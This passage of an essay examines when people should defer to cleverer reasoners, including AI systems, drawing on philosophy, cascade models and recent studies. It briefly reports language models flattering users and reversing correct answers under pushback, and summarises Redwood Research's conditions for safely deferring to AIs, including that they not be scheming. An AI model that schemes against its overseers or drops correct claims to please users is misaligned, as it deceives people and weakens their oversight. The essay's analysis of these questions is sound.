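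People can also add their judgment to an AI system's without overruling it. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic cases. Groups that pooled diagnoses from people and AI models were more accurate than either kind alone, because the two made different mistakes. Human judgment was valuable here as a separate source of evidence, which is how the total evidence view treats it.

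### Huemer against thinking for yourself

The philosopher Michael Huemer goes further than most defenders of pre-emption. In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, he considers an ordinary person who wants to form a true belief about a public controversy, or at least avoid a false one. This person could adopt the view of most experts, suspend judgment, or assess the arguments without weighing who endorses them. Teachers usually recommend the last option, which they call critical thinking.

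You can think a question through yourself, defer to experts, or suspend judgment. Huemer argues that thinking it through yourself is never the best option. If the experts agree, you will either reach their conclusion and gain nothing, or reach a different one and probably be wrong. If the experts disagree, then even people with great advantages over you can't settle the question reliably, so he concludes that you should suspend judgment.

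Huemer supports this with a puzzle. A student who has passed a critical thinking course tells a professor that he has studied a difficult question in ethics and reached a conclusion. Hardly any professor would adopt the conclusion on the student's word. Huemer asks why the student should trust the conclusion himself if his method isn't reliable enough for the professor to trust it.

Huemer rejects the compromise of weighing your own assessment together with the experts' opinions. He argues that your assessment deserves so little weight that it can hardly improve the result, and that the temptation to overrate it is strong. Vaccaro and colleagues' results give some support to the second claim, which is about psychology. He makes exceptions for personal decisions on which no expert has published, and for subjects where you have good reason to think bias has made experts reason worse than ordinary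 people.

The economist Friedman replies that few controversies fall within one field. A climatologist can predict temperatures better than he can, but has no special knowledge of the economics needed to estimate what the change will cost. He also thinks bias is normal among experts on politically charged questions, because they can lose friends and promotions for reaching an unpopular conclusion. And if everyone deferred to experts, partisans would have more reason to fight over who counts as one.

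Friedman judges the people arguing as well as their arguments. Suppose someone claims that the death penalty doesn't deter murder because US states that have it also have more murders. An educated reader can see that high murder rates might have led those states to adopt it. A writer who never mentions this possibility is either dishonest or incompetent, and you can disregard their conclusions. This method works well for eliminating bad arguers, but it doesn't show that the remaining ones are right. A reader who looks harder for faults on one side will also eliminate more people from that side.

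Huemer largely agreed in a comment on Friedman's post. He thinks that people as clever and well informed as Friedman should think issues through for themselves, but that such people are very rare and most others will do it badly. He also noted that Friedman had appealed to what most economists believe when criticising an economist for changing his view of minimum wages. Huemer's exception for people like Friedman is hard to apply, because many more people will think they qualify than actually do.

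Huemer's argument is weaker for someone facing a single critic than for public controversies. Experts have no consensus on whether the nurse should become a statistician, and she knows things about her aims that they don't. Huemer himself makes an exception for personal decisions like hers. She can still defer to experts on the parts of her decision they have studied, such as how many statisticians find jobs.

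### Knowingly disagreeing with your superiors

Many people keep disagreeing with someone they admit is more capable than they are on a question. Frances, in *The Reflective Epistemic Renegade*, calls such people renegades and thinks most philosophers are renegades about some of their beliefs. In his clearest case, a philosopher studies a claim, concludes that it is true, and then sees a poll in which 98 of the 100 people he recognises as his superiors on the subject think it is false. So do 392 of 400 others who are neither his superiors nor his inferiors.

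Frances argues that the philosopher would be foolish to stay as confident as he was, even if his reasoning was perfect and the claim is true. The poll is strong evidence that there are good arguments against the claim which he has missed or hasn't appreciated. People who are excellent at judging the arguments in front of them can be bad at allowing for arguments they haven't seen.

He allows four kinds of exception, some of them tentatively:

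- You have traced the whole disagreement to an assumption that your superiors admit they cannot defend.
- Many more of your superiors agree with you than disagree, say by ten to one.
- You think that a superior has slipped on this occasion, and you have never considered what would follow if you said so every time.
- You used an extremely reliable method and have better evidence that you applied it properly than that the other person did.

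The third exception is fragile, as Frances says, because a moment's thought destroys it. Suppose a mathematician whose objections are right 90 per cent of the time makes five independent objections to a proof. The proof's author can easily tell himself that the mathematician must have been careless about any one of them. But the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000.

Frances illustrates the last exception with a restaurant bill of $288 split among six people. If you work out $48 each in your head and your friend gets $46, you should suspend judgment. If you did the division slowly on paper and feel alert and sober, you can reasonably conclude that your friend made a mistake, because you know more about your own condition than about his. This applies even if he is usually better at arithmetic than you. But it applies only when your method is about as reliable as long division,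 and an amateur's judgment about whether a theorem permits the swap on page four is less reliable than that.

You can give up a belief without giving up the work based on it. Frances sees nothing wrong with pursuing a line of research that nearly all your superiors think is mistaken, provided that you don't believe its conclusions. He treats a doctor's choice of treatment differently. If 98 per cent of the doctors she regards as her superiors prefer another treatment and a life is at stake, she may give the treatment they prefer while suspending judgment about which is better. The amateur has more freedom because no life depends on the theorem, and can keep trying to prove it without believing that page four is sound.

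## What are the dangers of deferring to those judged cleverer?

Deferring to a better reasoner can make each person more accurate while making their group worse at finding the truth. Economists call the simplest case an information cascade, which Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described in 1992.

### How a group stops learning

Suppose 100 people judge in turn whether a proof is flawed or sound, when both are equally likely. Each reads it and forms an impression that is right 70 per cent of the time. Each also hears all the earlier verdicts, but not the reasons for them.

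1. The first person has the impression that the proof is flawed and says so.
2. The second person has the same impression and also says "flawed". If the second impression had been "sound", the two would have cancelled out. Assume that people follow their own impression in a tie.
3. The third person has the impression that the proof is sound. But the odds of a flaw are 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7, or 7 to 3, so the third person should say "flawed" anyway.
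4. The fourth person realises that the third would have said "flawed" in either case, and so learns nothing from that verdict. The fourth is in the same position as the third was, and so is everyone afterwards.

Copying begins as soon as one verdict is two ahead of the other, which happens within the first four people in 82 per cent of groups. The first two people both form the right impression 49 per cent of the time and both form the wrong one 9 per cent of the time. If they disagree, the process starts again, so the group eventually settles on the wrong verdict about 16 per cent of the time (9 ÷ 58). Dozens of people then agree, based on only two impressions' worth of evidence. If all 100 had voted without hearing one another, the majority would have been right more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

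Now suppose the first speaker is much cleverer and is right 90 per cent of the time. Everyone copies her from the start, because even for someone whose own impression contradicts hers, the odds are still almost 4 to 1 that she is right. The group is then right 90 per cent of the time, but the other 99 readings of the proof have no effect on its answer. If people mistakenly believe she is that good when she is no better than they are, the group is right 70 per cent of the time, which is worse than when nobody had a reputation.

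Everyone in this example reasons correctly, unlike the followers of Goldman's guru, who believed him blindly. The trouble is that they hear others' verdicts without the reasons, and before giving their own verdicts.

In a 1997 laboratory experiment by Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt, cascades formed in roughly 70 per cent of the rounds in which they were possible. But one person with strong evidence, such as a counterexample that others can check, can break a cascade, because that evidence can outweigh the two impressions on which the cascade rests. People also copy less than the model predicts. Georg Weizsäcker's 2010 analysis of 13 experiments found that the average participant went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong were at least 2 to 1. This reluctance made individuals less accurate but gave later participants more to learn from.

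### One critic's agenda

A single critique can also make people's judgments converge, because it draws everyone's attention to the same strengths and weaknesses. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) report a very small study that may show this in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*. They had ChatGPT 5.1 write a critique, without a score, of one paper that the ICLR conference had rejected in 2025. Three researchers and a PhD student read the critique and then scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. On the conference's scale, 5 is just below the threshold for acceptance and 6 is just above it. The four original reviewers had given the paper 3, 6, 6 and 8.

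All four said this was easier than ordinary reviewing, and only two looked at the paper. One of those two thought the procedure made the result worse and worried that the critique was biased.

Four people and one paper are far too few to show that the critique caused the agreement. Wang and colleagues offer anchoring (staying close to the first assessment one sees) only as a possible explanation. They had chosen the paper partly because its original reviewers disagreed so much, so any new group would probably have disagreed less. ChatGPT gave the paper an 8 when scoring it from the same critique, so the critique didn't clearly imply a borderline score. In a 2024 trial with 108 researchers, Ryan Liu and colleagues found no significant evidence that reviewers stay anchored to their own first scores, though anchoring to someone else's critique may be different.

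Even without anchoring, relying on the same critique can make a group miss more flaws while each member catches more. Suppose four reviewers working independently would each notice a certain flaw half of the time. At least one would notice it 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). If all four instead rely on a critique that reports such flaws 70 per cent of the time, the group will catch it only 70 per cent of the time. Using several AI critics helps less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same points.

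### "Cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or deliberation. They tested for it in three experiments with 1,372 people, using questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

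In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone, and 238 others could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others. People consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 93 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 80 per cent of the time.

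| | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 46 |
| Chatbot available and right | 71 |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 32 |

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, and their confidence didn't fall significantly when more of its answers were wrong. Time pressure in the second experiment and bonuses with feedback in the third changed how well people did but didn't eliminate the pattern. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

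These results are less damning than the name suggests. The chatbot was wrong about half of the time, yet people with access to it got about 51 per cent of the questions right on average, compared with 46 per cent for those without it. If people behaved the same way regardless of the chatbot's accuracy, access would help them as long as it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave say that surrender can be rational when the system is better than the user. The experiment also can't distinguish people who didn't check a wrong answer from people who checked it and were fooled, and it is easy to be fooled by questions like these. The increase in confidence is more worrying, because people who feel sure have less reason to look for a mistake.

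### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who receive a criticism they can't assess may do best to suspend judgment. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to do so. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that a language model would probably get wrong, and the model they used nearly always did. The table shows how often participants declined.

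| Experiment | Declined without AI (%) | Declined with AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI system, on request | 36 | 6 |
| 1b: wrong answers written in advance, on request | 44 | 3 |
| 2: no money at stake | 17 | 1 |
| 2: 10 cents gained or lost per answer | 21 | 2 |
| 3: no money at stake | 32 | 2 |
| 3: 10 cents, with a reminder before each question | 41 | 8 |
| 4: AI answer shown automatically, no money at stake | 35 | 1 |
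| 4: AI answer shown automatically, 10 cents | 39 | 7 |

In the second experiment, without money at stake, people with access to AI were right 10 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for people without it. Their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that deferring here can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Someone who has found chatbots right about most things has some reason to believe one about a football shirt. The experiments therefore show what happens when a usually trusted adviser fails, but not how often it fails. Some newer models often answered all but the hardest of the questions correctly.

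With 10 cents at stake, participants asked for advice less often and were right more often (17 per cent of the time instead of 10 in the second experiment). This suggests that they could tell some of the advice was doubtful, but didn't act on their doubts when no money was at stake.

### Losing the skill to judge

Someone who defers for long enough may lose the ability to judge for themselves. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun to use AI in some of their colonoscopies. Before they began using it, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients. A few months afterwards, they found them in only 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without AI. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

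Randomised experiments show that AI can also keep people from learning a skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. These students solved 48 per cent more practice problems than the others but scored 17 per cent lower on a later exam taken without GPT-4. In a 2026 experiment, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar set of tools. Those who could use AI scored 50 per cent on a quiz soon afterwards, while the others scored 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code.

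That last result matters most for people who receive criticism, because they need to be able to find errors in order to judge it. The amateur can check the objection about dividing by x − 1 on page seven only because they still do algebra. If a chatbot did all their algebra for a few years, they might have to take even that objection on trust, and each time they deferred, it would become harder to avoid deferring again.

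The loss depends on how people use the system. Bastani and colleagues gave another group a version of GPT-4 that offered hints written with teachers' help and didn't give away answers. Those students did even better in practice and about as well on the exam as students who had never had AI. Similarly, a critic who suggests checking the case x = 1 and lets the recipient find the error may do less harm than one who rewrites the page.

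### When an AI system appears to think

Many AI systems display a "chain of thought", the intermediate text they generate before an answer, or a summary of it. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that this text can make a system seem a superior thinker. It contains phrases that a person thinking hard might use, such as "upon reconsidering the evidence", so users come to see the system as something that reasons. Users don't defer to everyone who reasons, but if they also believe that AI is more intelligent or objective than people, the system looks to them like a superior mind to defer to. They may then assume that a system that is good at one task is good at others. The nurse, for example, might believe an AI system's verdict on her whole career plan because she has watched it work carefully through her fees and lost wages.

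Lack and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't test it in an experiment. They say that visible reasoning doesn't necessarily increase deference, but they cite evidence that the displayed steps don't always match how a model reached its answer, and that an explanation can increase trust even when its content is random. Someone whose washing machine keeps finishing later than its timer shows soon learns how much to trust the timer, but a chatbot's mistakes are often much harder to notice.

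They conclude that developers and teachers should discourage people from asking AI systems to explain their answers. That advice is too broad when the system is giving criticism. If its explanation includes a counterexample, the recipient can check it, whether or not the system really found the flaw that way. The warning does apply when recipients treat an explanation as evidence of careful thought without checking any of its steps.

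### What happens when users object

A natural defence against a cleverer critic is to push back and see whether the critic gives way. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied how 14 language models respond to pushback by asking each one 210 questions about health, law, history and other subjects, then challenging the answers with remarks such as "That's completely false" or "You're not qualified to advise on this". An AI judge classified the 32,340 replies.

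The models kept their original claim in 65 per cent of replies, softened it in 18 per cent, dropped it in 15 per cent and replaced it with another in 1.5 per cent. They were far more agreeable in tone, and praised, apologised to or otherwise sided with the user in 85 per cent of replies. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59 per cent of those still kept the original claim. A user who takes "I apologise" as a concession will therefore often be wrong. The models often referred users who asked for advice to somebody else, such as a doctor or lawyer. They did so in 57 per cent of replies about health advice but only 6 per cent of replies to factual questions.

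GPT-5.2 dropped its claim after 0.8 per cent of challenges, and a small DeepSeek model did so after 40 per cent. Neither rate is good or bad by itself, because the results don't show how often the original answers were right. But if a model almost never drops a claim, the fact that it kept one is almost no evidence that the claim is right. Suppose 80 per cent of GPT-5.2's answers were right and it dropped only wrong ones. An answer it kept would then have about an 81 per cent chance of being right.

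An AI system can also mislead people by giving way when challenged. Alnasser and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Philippe Laban and colleagues, in which models reversed about 46 per cent of their answers when a user simply asked "are you sure?", and became less accurate on average. A system might withdraw its objection to page seven because the amateur sounded annoyed, even though the division by x − 1 is still invalid. A challenge is more useful if it includes a reason the system can assess.

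### Rejecting criticism that is right

People also lose accuracy by ignoring those who reason better. In experiments published in 2000, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger found that people who received someone else's estimate of a quantity usually stayed closer to their own. In many such studies, people move only about 30 per cent of the way towards the advice.

Suppose your estimates are typically off by 10 units and an adviser's by 5, and your errors are independent of the adviser's. If you move 30 per cent of the way towards the adviser's estimate, your typical error will be about 7.2. If you adopt the adviser's estimate completely, it will be 5. The best you can do is move 80 per cent of the way, which gives a typical error of about 4.5. In this example, deferring completely is much better than moving only 30 per cent of the way, but slightly worse than weighting the two estimates correctly.

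One explanation is that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Criticism is even harder to accept, since doing so means admitting a mistake and often redoing the work.

People can be particularly unforgiving of machines. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people bet on forecasts by either a statistical model or a person, for example of how well business students would do. People who had first watched the model forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform the human forecaster. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

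A visible mistake is a good reason to trust a forecaster less, but the participants' only alternative to the model was a person who made larger mistakes. Similarly, an author who finds that an AI critic was wrong about one paragraph may dismiss its other nine objections without considering how often they have misjudged their own paragraphs.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that laypeople gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced forecasters discounted the same advice, which made them less accurate. So whether people trust machines too much or too little seems to depend on what they have seen the machine do and how expert they feel.

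Experts may also fail to use good advice they have asked for. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors who could use GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some of the doctors may have rejected its suggestions, and others may not have known how to ask for them.

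Giving people a little control can reduce their aversion to using a model. In a later experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues let some participants adjust the model's forecasts slightly. These participants were much more willing to use the model, even when they could make only tiny adjustments, and they forecast better than participants who had to choose between the model and their own judgment. An author may likewise accept more of a good critique if they can decide how to make each change.

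### Deferring to a superintelligence

Under Nick Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference, humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than human beliefs, as the EA Forum summarizes the reasoning. Bostrom proposed this in *Superintelligence* (2014) while discussing which values to give such a system. He worried that today's moral beliefs are probably wrong in ways nobody has noticed, and that people might make those errors permanent.

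If the superintelligence is more reliable on a question, the reasoning for deferring to it is the same as Raz's argument for following an authority. But that reasoning concerns what it believes, and people would have only what it told them. It could misreport even excellent beliefs. If everyone deferred to it, they would also share all its mistakes, and nobody would form the independent judgments that might reveal them, as in a cascade that begins with the first speaker.

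Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research sets out conditions that address the first of these problems. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, deferring means letting AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. For this to go well, Greenblatt thinks the systems must meet three conditions:

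- They aren't scheming, which means secretly working against the people who rely on them.
- They are aligned and effective at the important tasks, so that they faithfully pursue people's interests even in work that is very hard to check.
- They are wise, meaning that their judgment is good even on questions where feedback is poor or absent.

The systems would also have to remain open to correction by people, who would keep control of long-term decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth. The first systems wouldn't need to be perfect if they were good enough to make their successors more trustworthy. Greenblatt is fairly confident that such a self-improving process is possible but unsure how easy it would be to start.

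Bostrom's argument gets stronger as the system becomes more capable. Greenblatt, however, would rather defer at first to systems no more capable than the best human experts, because less capable systems are less likely to scheme and people can understand more of their work. Under Greenblatt's conditions, then, a large advantage in reasoning can be a reason for caution.

The condition about wisdom is the hardest to verify. On questions without feedback, a system has no track record, so people would have to infer its wisdom from its performance on other questions. Greenblatt thinks that deferring in a hurry would pose huge risks and that gaining more time would be much better.

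### The dispute of November 2026

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and that many of these employees thought it should in many cases. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. After it appeared, the leaders of AI companies argued publicly about large-scale deference.

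It also quoted earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, referring to decisions that lives depend on. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson for Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued for human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

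Other leaders had already spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the view attributed to Anthropic's staff was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, though not everyone who held it thought a handover would be good.

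Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes him as saying that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He opposes letting AI govern society but thinks it is often desirable to let it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). Axios stood by its original report.

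All these leaders work for companies that sell AI and need the public's trust, so their statements are weak evidence of what the companies will do. Each says that people should remain in charge of society, but they don't say how to decide which tasks to hand over, or when a series of delegated tasks amounts to government. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that people could lose control without any formal handover, because they would no longer understand the finance, politics and science that affect them.

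Supporters of handing more decisions to AI often cite self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less if the cars have fewer accidents than human drivers. This argument is strong for driving because anyone can count accidents and nearly everyone wants fewer of them. It is much weaker for government, because no country can go through the same decade under both human and AI rule to compare the results, and even if it could, its citizens would disagree about which had gone better.
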